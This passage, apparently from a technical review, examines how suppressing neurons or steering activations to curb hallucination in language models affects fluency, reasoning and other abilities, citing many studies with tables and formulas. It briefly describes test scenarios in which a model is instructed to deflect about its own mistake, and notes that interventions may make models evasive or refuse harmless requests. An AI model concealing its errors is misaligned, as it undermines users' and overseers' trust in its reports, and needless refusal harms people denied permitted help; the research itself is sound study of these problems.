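| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

If the lists were random, we would expect almost no neuron to appear on all seven. The overlap also varies widely between models. In GPT-OSS, no neuron is on all seven lists, although many of the neurons that matter for legal tasks also matter for mathematics or medicine. In Llama, more than a third of the neurons that matter most for any one task also matter most for the other six.

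These shared neurons seem to cause much of the damage to other abilities. In both Qwen3 models, setting the top 0.5% of neurons for one task to zero also brought scores on nearly all the other tasks close to zero. When Onami and colleagues left the shared neurons alone and suppressed the rest, scores collapsed only on the task used to identify the neurons. In Qwen3-8B, that meant sparing 316 of 5,529 neurons. Nobody has reported whether any H-Neurons belong to such a shared group, though this would be easy to check.

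### When following the passage is the right answer

Even if a neuron linked to over-compliance did only one thing, people would still disagree about whether to suppress it. Suppose it makes the model rely on the prompt instead of what it learned in training. Gao and colleagues count it as a fault when a model follows FaithEval's made-up passages, but a company that uses a model to answer questions from its own documents needs the model to follow the text.

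How the same change can be a gain or a loss is easy to calculate. Take questions where the passage and the model's memory disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let p be the share of cases where the passage is right, and f the share where the model follows it. Then

accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Suppose suppression lowers the share of answers that follow the supplied passage from 80% to 70%. If every passage is false, as in this part of FaithEval, accuracy about the world rises from 20% to 30%. In a well-kept document system, 95% of passages might be true, and accuracy would fall from 77% to 68%. Suppression breaks even when half the passages are true, so it helps only if the supplied text is wrong more often than the model's memory.

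This assumes that a model that stops following the passage will answer from memory. It might decline to answer instead, which would be safer in the first case but still unhelpful in the second. None of the four compliance benchmarks Gao and colleagues used includes true passages that contradict the model's memory, so their results can't show how much of the drop in compliance users would welcome.

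The sycophancy and false-premise tests are similarly ambiguous, because a model can also score well on them by being stubborn or objecting to everything. Resisting jailbreaks is more clearly desirable, but the model might also start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

An ideal intervention would make the model follow true passages but not false ones. Turning a neuron down by a fixed factor can't do that unless the neuron is already more active for false passages. If it is equally active for both, suppression only changes how much the model follows passages in general, whether they are true or false.

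### How much suppression does it take?

Researchers have measured how damage grows as more neurons are suppressed, though they chose those neurons for their importance. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen3-4B for neurons that support programming. They scored each neuron by how strongly and consistently it pushed in the direction of its block's total output while the model solved programming problems. They then excluded any neuron that also scored highly on Wikipedia text, and set the top-ranked share of the remaining neurons to zero in every layer.

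The model has 36 layers with 9,728 feed-forward neurons each, so the smallest dose is about ten neurons per layer. The problems used to choose the neurons came from MBPP+, and HumanEval+ is a separate programming test.

| Share suppressed in each layer | Neurons in the whole model, about | HumanEval+, % correct | MBPP+, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.10% | 350 | 82.9 | 75.9 |
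| 0.25% | 880 | 75.6 | 64.3 |
| 0.50% | 1,750 | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| 0.75% | 2,630 | 23.2 | 33.9 |
| 1.00% | 3,500 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

At the lowest level of suppression, the HumanEval+ score fell by 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164. The MBPP+ score fell by more than 6 points, or about 24 problems out of 378. Testing only on HumanEval+ would have made the suppression look harmless. When suppression reached 1%, the model could hardly program.

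The highest dose also affected other abilities, but unevenly. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 85.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 87.3% to 75.1% on problems from the American AMC competitions. Scores rose on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, by a point on one and by 7 points (14 of 198 questions) on the other. This fits the idea that damage spreads to related skills, since mathematics and programming presumably have more in common with each other than with recalling facts.

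There are far fewer than 3,500 H-Neurons, but suppressing a small number of neurons can still damage other abilities. When Wang, Liu and colleagues skipped the Wikipedia filter, they suppressed only five feed-forward neurons per layer, 180 in all. That is 0.05% of the total, close to the 0.035% that Gao and colleagues selected in Mistral-7B. The result depended almost entirely on which 180 neurons they chose.

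| How they chose the 180 neurons | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 83.5 | 82.3 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| Activation times gradient | 5.5 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 15.3 |
| Their own score, no filter | 0.0 | 74.3 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
| AttnLRP, which traces an output back through the layers | 83.5 | 74.9 | 95.0 | 81.8 |

Suppressing one list of 180 neurons ruined the model, while suppressing another lowered its score on a single test by 7 points. The third row is odd, because a model that solves 74% of one set of programming problems should also solve some of HumanEval+. Perhaps suppression disrupted the model's ability to write answers in the form HumanEval+ requires. Suppressing the same 180 neurons also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 741%, yet the general knowledge score didn't fall. With the filter on, suppressing about 3,500 neurons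 raised that perplexity by less than 3%.

These experiments show that suppressing neurons isn't necessarily safe just because it affects fewer than one in a thousand. They don't show how much harm suppressing H-Neurons would do, because the neurons were chosen differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal would damage the model. Gao and colleagues chose neurons that predicted false answers, and avoided sets whose suppression lowered TriviaQA scores too much.

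Onami and colleagues found a similar curve for legal reasoning and their other tasks. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy changed little when they suppressed up to about 100 of the top-ranked neurons, then clearly declined between roughly 100 and 1,000. When they suppressed 0.3% of all neurons, some models lost only the ability to do the task used to select those neurons. At 1%, accuracy on nearly every task fell to almost zero.

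Suppressing random neurons, which served as their control, sometimes changed accuracy substantially, though their summary says it leaves performance almost unchanged. The summary is right about most tasks in the Qwen3 models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy on Chinese legal questions from 25.0% to 46.4% and lowered it on Swiss ones from 35.0% to 9.8%. In GPT-OSS-20B, it raised accuracy on PIQA, a common-sense test with two options, from 11.2% to 38.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

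A model that scores far below chance is probably giving answers in a form that the grader can't read. Some of these score changes may therefore reflect a change in answer format, while the model's legal knowledge or common sense stays much the same. This makes the individual scores, including some of the apparent collapses, less reliable as measures of ability. It also shows that suppression can change a score by 20 points or more even when no one has found the neurons responsible for the ability.

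### When other components compensate

Other parts of the network can hide the effect of suppressing a neuron, both because many neurons carry similar information (redundancy) and because later components adjust their own contributions to compensate for the missing one (self-repair). Wang, Liu and colleagues mention this kind of compensation as a problem for methods that score a component by its direct effect on the output, citing 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues.

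Suppose a neuron adds 0.8 to the score of "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and a later block normally subtracts 0.3 from any candidate that is far ahead. If we suppress the neuron, "Sydney" is no longer far ahead, so the block subtracts nothing and the score falls by only 0.5. If "Sydney" originally led "Canberra" by 0.6, the model still gives the wrong answer, even though a drop of the full 0.8 would have changed it.

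Compensation by other neurons could protect the model's grammar when someone suppresses a neuron that contributes to it, but it could equally protect the error that the person wanted to remove. If many neurons contribute to the false answer but few share some useful function of the suppressed neuron, suppression damages that function and does little to correct the error. The reverse is also possible, and would be ideal.

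When Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero, error rates barely moved. The neurons may have had no influence, or other components may have made up for them. In either case, the obvious next step is to suppress more neurons, or to suppress them more strongly. But that step took Qwen3-4B from losing one programming problem to losing nearly all of them. Finding no side effects at a setting too weak to change the answers therefore doesn't show that a setting strong enough to change them would have none.

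## What does pushing a model towards truth cost in fluency and reasoning?

Researchers have rarely measured how much neuron suppression harms fluency and reasoning. Most measurements come from steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's running representation. Some of these findings should apply to suppression too, because suppressing a neuron also shifts that representation, along the neuron's own vector. This shift changes the input to every later component that responds to that direction. Suppression should therefore cause similar kinds of damage, and they should be similarly hard to detect.

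Strong steering probably does more damage than turning down ten neurons, because setting a neuron to zero can't remove more than the neuron was contributing. If its activation is 2 and its vector has length 1, suppression shifts the representation by at most 2, while a steering vector can be as long as the researcher likes. Suppression also has no effect on tokens where the neuron is inactive. The difference in damage is smaller for a neuron with roughly the same activation at every token, because suppressing it amounts to adding the same vector everywhere. The difference disappears for amplification, which has no upper limit.

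### An early method for steering towards truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models through their attention heads. Using 5,918 pairs of questions and answers from TruthfulQA, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to predict whether the answer was true. Many classifiers did no better than guessing, but the best one for LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, was right on 83.3% of the pairs not used in training.

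They kept only the best heads. While the model wrote its answer, they added this vector to the output of each one, at every new token:

α σ θ

Here θ is the direction that separates true from false answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is the strength. With α = 2, for example, the output moves two standard deviations towards "true" for every question.

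In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gains were smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions.

Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a strong push can raise the score by making the model evasive. Their main measure therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. A model with 90% true and 40% informative answers scores 36%, while one with 60% true and 90% informative answers scores 54%. They leave the strength of the push, α, to the user, who can set it higher if avoiding false answers matters most, or lower if the answers also need to be helpful.

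Later work also found losses outside TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues tested three steering methods on common-sense, coding and mathematics questions, and accuracy fell quickly as truthfulness rose.

### More honest, but worse at exams

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. In their scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and its instructions are to deflect when the user asks about it. A second model scores how fully it admits the mistake, from 0 to 100. This tests whether the model discloses what it has been told, rather than whether it knows more facts.

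Of the three methods compared, the uniform method adds the same vector at every token. The other two change a token's representation only if it lies on the dishonest side of a boundary along the honesty direction. The target method moves it to a fixed point far on the honest side, and the mirror method moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

| Method | Honesty under dishonest instructions | Coherence | Honesty on MASK, % | MMLU, % |
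|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

MASK is a separate benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Without steering, the model scores 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence when instructed to be honest.

The target method lowered the score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, by about 16 points. The mirror method lowered it by about 3 and stayed close to the unsteered model on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Herbster and colleagues explain that in Llama, tokens from questions unrelated to honesty often fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the target method "corrects" them too.

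An invented example shows why this hurts one method more than the other. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and honest responses average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the strength in the table, the target method sets its target at 4.6, which is 36 standard deviations above that average. It moves a dishonest token at −1 by 5.6 and a neutral one at −0.1 by 4.7, nearly as far. The mirror method moves a token by 2α times its distance from the boundary. With α = 4, the dishonest token moves by 8 and the neutral one by only 0.8.

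The mirror method's advantage may come partly from its weaker effect, since it raised honesty in the scenarios to only 62. But on MASK it scored within 2 points of the uniform method, while losing about 10 fewer points on MMLU. So how a method chooses which tokens to change seems to matter, as well as how strongly it changes them.

The coherence scores barely reflected these losses. Herbster and colleagues only considered settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the target method passed their fluency check even though it cut the model's MMLU score by a fifth.

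Altering only a few units can still lower accuracy substantially. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that changes a short list of sparse-autoencoder features. They used it to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as "funny" or "concise", while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion one. Asking for the style in the prompt instead did not lower accuracy.

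The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the style. The smaller model still got 61% right when steered to be concise, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when steered to be educational. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues also tested only one strength per style, so weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less.

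### What happens to the text

Writing quality can also suffer. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted.

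These averages cover all trials, so they may include strengths too impractical to use. The curves are more useful because they show how the results changed with strength. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the behaviour became more pronounced up to a point and then faded, while coherence fell steadily from the start, so going past that point made both worse.

Bas and Novak found that steering worked well for personality traits, scoring 90.8 against 87.9 for prompting the same model, but badly for imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. They think steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. If that is right, steering a model towards truth should more easily make it more cautious than better informed. They also found that hallucination was one of the easiest behaviours to increase, with steering raising its score by more than 60 points over prompting.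 They didn't test whether steering in the opposite direction reduces it.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) looked at fluency more closely in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used three steering methods, including inference-time intervention, to try to make four small models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. A larger model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and following the instruction.

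In base models, steering that introduced the concept made the text much less fluent, largely because it became repetitive. In instruction-tuned models, the text stayed fluent, but the concept hardly appeared more often than without steering. Measuring only fluency in the tuned models would therefore make the methods seem harmless, when they mostly had no effect.

This resistance isn't universal, since Herbster and colleagues changed a tuned model's behaviour a great deal. The difference may be due to the tasks. Herbster and colleagues restored a trait the model already shows under normal instructions, whereas Macocco and colleagues asked models to bring carrots into unrelated stories.

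Steering did better at removing a behaviour. All three steering methods reduced toxic language more than prompting or fine-tuning did. This is mildly encouraging for suppression, which also tries to remove a behaviour, though toxic wording is much easier to recognise than a factual error such as a wrong date.

### How fluency measures can miss damage

Perplexity is the usual check on fluency. It is calculated from the probability p that a model gives to each actual next token:

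perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If every token has a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2. Lower values mean more predictable text.

One of the two ways researchers use perplexity is to measure how well the altered model predicts ordinary human text. Li and colleagues did this with cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. This measure can miss the loss of a particular skill, because most ordinary text doesn't require it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues suppressed programming neurons in Qwen3-4B, perplexity on Wikipedia barely rose, even though the model could hardly program afterwards.

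The other way to measure fluency is to have a separate, unaltered model calculate the perplexity of the altered model's text. Macocco and colleagues compared this with their fluency ratings and found a correlation of 0. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. If each word of such a loop has a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is about 1.1, close to the best possible score of 1. Original writing whose words each have a probability of 0.1 gets a much worse score of 10.

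Li and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares next-token probabilities before and after the intervention and is zero when they are unchanged. It can reveal changes that barely affect perplexity, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so correcting "Sydney" to "Canberra" raises it just as a new error would.

Counting repeated words is a surprisingly good way to measure fluency. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6, and writing it twice lowers the ratio to 0.3. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, the ratio correlated with rated fluency at 0.81, by far the best result among the measures that take little compute.

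It worked well there because repetition was the main fault. But even a list of unrelated words has a perfect ratio of 1, and shorter answers tend to have higher ratios, so a method that shortens the model's answers could appear to improve its writing. Repetition can also build up slowly. When Herbster and colleagues used the uniform method to make Llama more compassionate, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% over a ten-turn conversation, which a test with one question and one answer would have missed.

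Judge models catch more kinds of bad writing, and they agree with people reasonably well. The judge used by Macocco and colleagues gave the same fluency score as a human rater for 1,004 of 1,188 texts. But a judge of fluency usually ignores content, so a fluent false answer gets the top score. Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.30 between the coherence of a response and whether its answer was right, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Very incoherent answers were usually wrong, but coherent ones could be wrong too.

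### Comparing many methods and side effects

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods for making a model express a given concept, using two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They measured side effects in eleven ways: fluency, relevance to the instruction, following precise instructions, language understanding, exam knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, two kinds of social bias, and two safety failures (obeying harmful requests and refusing harmless ones).

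The average loss is the mean of the losses on each measure, after rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1. The strongest steering methods made the models express the concept more clearly than prompting did, but every one that did so also had a larger average loss than prompting. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average losses were 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

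An average loss of 0.09 could mean that all eleven measures fell by 9 points, or that one fell from a perfect score to zero and the other ten stayed the same. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to check whether their result depended on weighting every measure equally. In over 99% of them, no other method beat prompting on both effect and average loss. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, this was true of 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. So prompting is the safer choice for most purposes, but someone who cares about only one or two abilities might find a steering method that suits them better.

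The next table shows some of their results for Gemma-2 2B, in English and averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All the numbers are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
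| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.04 |

DiffMean, which uses the usual difference between two averages as its steering vector, worked equally well in all the languages, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much outside English as in English. Measuring side effects only in the language used to build the vector can therefore understate them considerably.

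AUSteer is the closest of these methods to neuron suppression, because it selects individual units of the model and scales them. It did very little harm to fluency and reasoning, but it also had no more effect on the concept than the random direction did. This result is therefore not evidence that scaling a few units can change a model's behaviour with little harm.

Some weak interventions improved scores on tests unrelated to the concept. Yang and colleagues examined this on MMLU by pushing the smaller model in the opposite direction. The gains disappeared or became losses, so they weren't a general benefit of disturbing the model slightly. The direction itself was apparently related to the tested ability, as one would expect if different features share neurons. Side effects can therefore be beneficial, but nobody can rely on that without testing.

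### Can anyone predict the side effects?

Knowing in advance which abilities are at risk would help. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for 67 behaviours, such as being concise, explaining in depth or refusing requests, in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

Steering can evidently change many other behaviours even when the text stays readable. For each behaviour, the researchers found the range of strengths at which the text didn't break down, and steered only within that range. A judge model then scored every response on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

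About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which responses became either more elaborate or more terse. The effects were not always symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to be thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Anyone who wants a model to admit what it doesn't know should probably check whether its answers have become less thorough.

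Because of such one-way effects, comparing two steering vectors can't work well as a forecast, since the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. Ong and colleagues used a different formula:

predicted effect = (W v) · r

Here v is the steering vector, and W is a matrix that estimates how a change in one layer will appear four or five layers later. The vector r is the direction in that later layer that indicates the behaviour. Both W and r are learned from the model's ordinary responses. If the result is positive, the behaviour should increase.

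For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the formula got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The formula doesn't give the size of an effect in usable units. It was also worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of which behaviours tend to change most, though making that list requires first steering the model in many ways.

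One could predict the effect of suppressing a neuron by putting its vector w_j into the same formula with a minus sign. Ong and colleagues didn't try this, and a single neuron's effects may be too small to predict. The behaviours they studied also don't include getting sums or dates right. For now, a researcher could use such a prediction to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the test, because the formula's predictions are wrong in about a quarter of cases.

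### Is there a strength that helps and does no harm?

Stronger pushes usually do more harm, but studies differ on whether the harm starts at once. In Bas and Novak's tests, coherence fell as soon as the strength rose. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.2-1B improved its accuracy on common-sense questions and school mathematics over a broad range of strengths up to 0.4, and that accuracy began to decline at 0.5. But the method was meant to improve accuracy on these tasks, so the results don't show how it affected the model's other abilities.

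*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found no strength at which steering towards correct reasoning consistently helped. Stronger steering changed more answers, but some got better and others got worse. Each setting was tried on only 16 problems, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Herbster and colleagues provide the best evidence that a setting can be harmless. Their mirror method raised Llama's compassion score from 25 to 71 when the model was instructed to be dismissive, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 82.2% to 82.1%. In Qwen3.6-27B, their target method raised honesty from 31 to 66 and preserved performance on the capability benchmarks, even though the same method had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. So a gain with no measured loss is possible for some traits in some models. Users of these methods have to search for such a setting again in each new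 model, and they need capability tests to find it, because Llama still produced coherent text at the setting that damaged its capabilities.

These successes concern how a model treats people and whether it admits to things it has been told. Nobody has shown a similar success in improving factual accuracy by suppressing neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, suppression didn't improve accuracy. For invented references, correct titles increased only under full suppression, and Chen and colleagues didn't test reasoning, coding or general knowledge at that setting.

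## Can a more selective intervention avoid the cost?

Uniform suppression weakens everything a neuron contributes, whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. Researchers have tried to be more selective by choosing components more carefully, adjusting the strength of the intervention for each one, and intervening only on some inputs. Most of their methods combine at least two of these approaches.

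### Editing a neuron along one direction

Steer2Edit, Sun and colleagues' method, uses a steering vector to decide which parts of the model to change, then edits their weights once. They used another model, QwQ-32B, to label 408 of the model's answers to TruthfulQA questions as truthful or hallucinated. For each attention and feed-forward block, they then computed a vector v in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for hallucinated answers from the average for truthful ones, so v points towards truthful answers.

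They then score every neuron and attention head by how well its typical output lines up with this direction:

g_i = cos(v_i, W_i μ_i)

W_i contains the component's output weights and μ_i is its average input. For a neuron, these are its column of W_down and its average activation. The cosine is 1 if the typical output points exactly towards truth and −1 if it points exactly away. The score determines the size of the edit:

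λ_i = sign(g_i) · max(|g_i| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here ρ limits the total amount of editing, and α controls how many components the method leaves alone. (This α is not the scaling factor from earlier sections.) With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the threshold ρα is 0.2 and the divisor is also 0.2. Three invented neurons would get these edits:

| Neuron | Score g | Edit size λ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
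| A | 0.30 | (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.20 = 0.5 | Pushes harder towards truth |
| B | −0.28 | −(0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.20 = −0.4 | Pushes less away from truth |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | No change |

The edit adds λ_i v̂_i k̂_iᵀ to W_i, where v̂_i is v_i rescaled to length 1 and k̂_i is W_iᵀv_i rescaled in the same way. This matrix has rank 1, so the edit can change the component's output only along the direction v̂_i. For a neuron, k̂_i is either 1 or −1, so the edit adds a multiple of v̂_i to the neuron's vector or subtracts one.

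Suppose the truthful direction v is (1, 0), and neuron B has the vector (−0.28, 0.96) and a positive average activation. The edit changes its vector to (0.12, 0.96), so the neuron no longer pushes away from truth, and the 0.96 component, which may help with grammar or arithmetic, is unchanged. Halving the neuron's activation would have the same effect as changing the vector to (−0.14, 0.48), which keeps half of the harmful component and loses half of the other. The edit therefore has an advantage over suppression, provided that v really is the direction of truth.

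If neuron A also has a positive average activation, its edit adds 0.5 in the same direction. Both edits push the output towards v, by an amount that depends on how active the neuron is. When applied to neurons, the method is closer to steering with a variable strength than to turning neurons down, so its gains are not evidence that suppression alone would work.

### What the edits gain and what they cost

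Sun and colleagues measure truthfulness by whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. They test other abilities with CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), Code-MMLU (programming questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Version | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA | Code-MMLU | GSM8K | Average of the last three |
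|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.3 | 71.8 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 65.8 |
| Edited, answers labelled by QwQ-32B | 53.1 | 66.9 | 52.7 | 68.5 | 62.7 |
| Edited, answers labelled by Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 73.2 | 66.3 |

The average advantage of 9.8% mentioned earlier is relative to steering. Compared with the unedited Llama, the main version of the edit gained 12.8 points in truthfulness but lost 3.1 points on average elsewhere, with a loss of 6.2 points in mathematics.

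The loss of capability depended considerably on which model labelled the answers. Claude disagreed with QwQ on 66 of the 408 answers. With Claude's labels and otherwise identical settings, the loss in mathematics shrank to 1.5 points, but the gain in truthfulness was also 2.5 points smaller, or about 10 of the roughly 409 questions left for evaluation. The average on the other tests rose slightly above the unedited model's, but only because of a gain on Code-MMLU.

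The truthfulness measure has a more serious problem. If each question pairs one true answer with one false one, guessing scores 50%, so the edited model barely beats chance. In one ablation (a test that removes part of a method), Sun and colleagues removed the threshold so that the edit affected components much more widely. This version of Llama scored zero on all three other tests but 57.95% on truthfulness, higher than the working edit. An edit can evidently raise this score by destroying a model's preference for popular misconceptions, without making the model more knowledgeable.

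That probably isn't the whole explanation for the main result, because the edited model keeps most of its abilities. Its score on a second hallucination benchmark, Expert-FACTOR, also rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. But a convincing test would have the edited model write its own answers and would count how many are right, wrong or declined.

In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a different edit preserved more mathematical ability. Steer2Edit scored 57.0% on TruthfulQA and 27.2% on GSM8K. A variant that chose k̂ differently scored 55.3% and 40.5%, so it lost 1.7 points of truthfulness but solved about 50% more mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues ranked their settings by truthfulness alone, so they may have passed over settings that did less damage to other abilities.

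Most of the truthfulness edits are to attention heads. In Gemma, editing neurons had so little effect that the final version edits only heads, mostly with a negative λ. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gain in Gemma comes mainly from suppressing components that promote hallucination. In both models, editing only neurons improved truthfulness much less than editing only heads, with similar side effects. The study's best evidence for suppression is therefore about attention heads rather than feed-forward neurons.

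### Tracing an error from its source

Wang, Li and colleagues, who argue that side effects are inevitable, designed LANCET to limit them. The method treats a hallucination as spreading through the network from a few source neurons.

One method looks for the sources of hallucination by multiplying each neuron's weights by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the neuron matters. It does this once for hallucinated answers and once for correct ones, then selects the neurons with the largest difference between the two scores. For example, a neuron that scored 0.9 on hallucinated answers and 0.2 on correct ones would rank above a neuron that scored 1.5 and 1.4, because its difference is 0.7 rather than 0.1, even though the second neuron matters more overall.

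The next step maps how the error might spread. For each pair of neurons, the method compares how strongly their activations correlate during hallucinations and during correct answers:

HDR = |ρ_hall − ρ_fact| ÷ |ρ_fact|

If the correlation is 0.6 during hallucinations and 0.2 otherwise, this "hallucination difference ratio" is 2. The ratios become link strengths in a graph, which an algorithm divides into clusters with strong links within them and weak links between them.

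The method then removes a fraction r of each neuron's weights:

r = r₀ × (largest HDR on a link into the neuron) × e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance to the nearest source, r₀ sets the overall strength, and λ controls how quickly the effect fades with distance. With r₀ = 0.2, λ = 1 and an HDR of 2, a neuron one step from a source loses about 15% of its weights, and a neuron two steps away loses about 5%. The method removes all of a source's weights and leaves the neurons that matter most for correct answers unchanged.

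The HDR can become very large when two neurons are almost uncorrelated during correct answers. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.02, it is 29, and r for a neuron one step away would be about 2.1, which would reverse the sign of that neuron's weights. The published formula has no upper limit, so a working version presumably caps r at 1.

The table compares LANCET with other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The TruthfulQA composite again combines truth and informativeness. The discourse score measures how faithfully the model handles relations between parts of a text, using passages from PDTB, a collection of texts annotated with these relations.

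| Method | TruthfulQA composite | Discourse faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.6 | 17.4 |
| Inference-time intervention | 59.9 | 14.8 |
| TruthX | 63.6 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuning on TruthfulQA | 62.5 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning on PDTB | 46.1 | 23.7 |
| LANCET | 67.8 | 27.6 |

*TruthX* (2024) describes a method intended to be selective. It trains a separate network to split the model's internal vectors into a part for meaning and a part for truthfulness, then shifts only the truthfulness part. In the comparison above, the method reduced the model's discourse score by two thirds, although in the paper's own evaluation, scores on five multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge rose by between 0.04 and 4.7 points.

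The discourse score is the product of three parts, so a large fall in one of them greatly lowers the overall score. For TruthX, robustness to counterfactual questions fell from 27.1 to 9.6, while the other two parts fell by less than 4 points each. The overall score therefore makes the damage look broader than it is.

When selecting source neurons for LANCET, Wang, Li and colleagues exclude any that matter a lot for general reasoning benchmarks, and the benchmark they name is PDTB. They then use PDTB to show that the method preserves faithfulness. Good performance on PDTB is therefore partly a result of the filter, and it doesn't show that the method preserves abilities the filter doesn't cover.

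The filter could explain why the score didn't fall, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 10.2 points. LANCET even beat the model fine-tuned on PDTB, which was meant to be the upper limit. A result this surprising needs independent replication, including a test without the filter, which none of the published ablations included.

LANCET also improved both scores in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, from 59.5 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA and from 15.1 to 23.7 on discourse. Plain inference-time intervention slightly improved both scores in that model too, so the two don't always conflict, even with simpler methods. Both models date from 2023, and neither was tested on mathematics, coding or fluency. LANCET also needs matched sets of hallucinated and correct answers, and Wang, Li and colleagues list the computation needed to build the graph as an obstacle to using it on larger models.

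### Choosing components and adjusting strength

An ablation of LANCET separates the benefit of choosing the right components from the benefit of adjusting how strongly to suppress them. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced its graded suppression with uniform suppression, Llama scored 64.4 on TruthfulQA and 22.4 on discourse. The uniform version kept 6.8 of the 10.2 points that full LANCET gained on TruthfulQA, and 5.0 of the 10.2 it gained on discourse.

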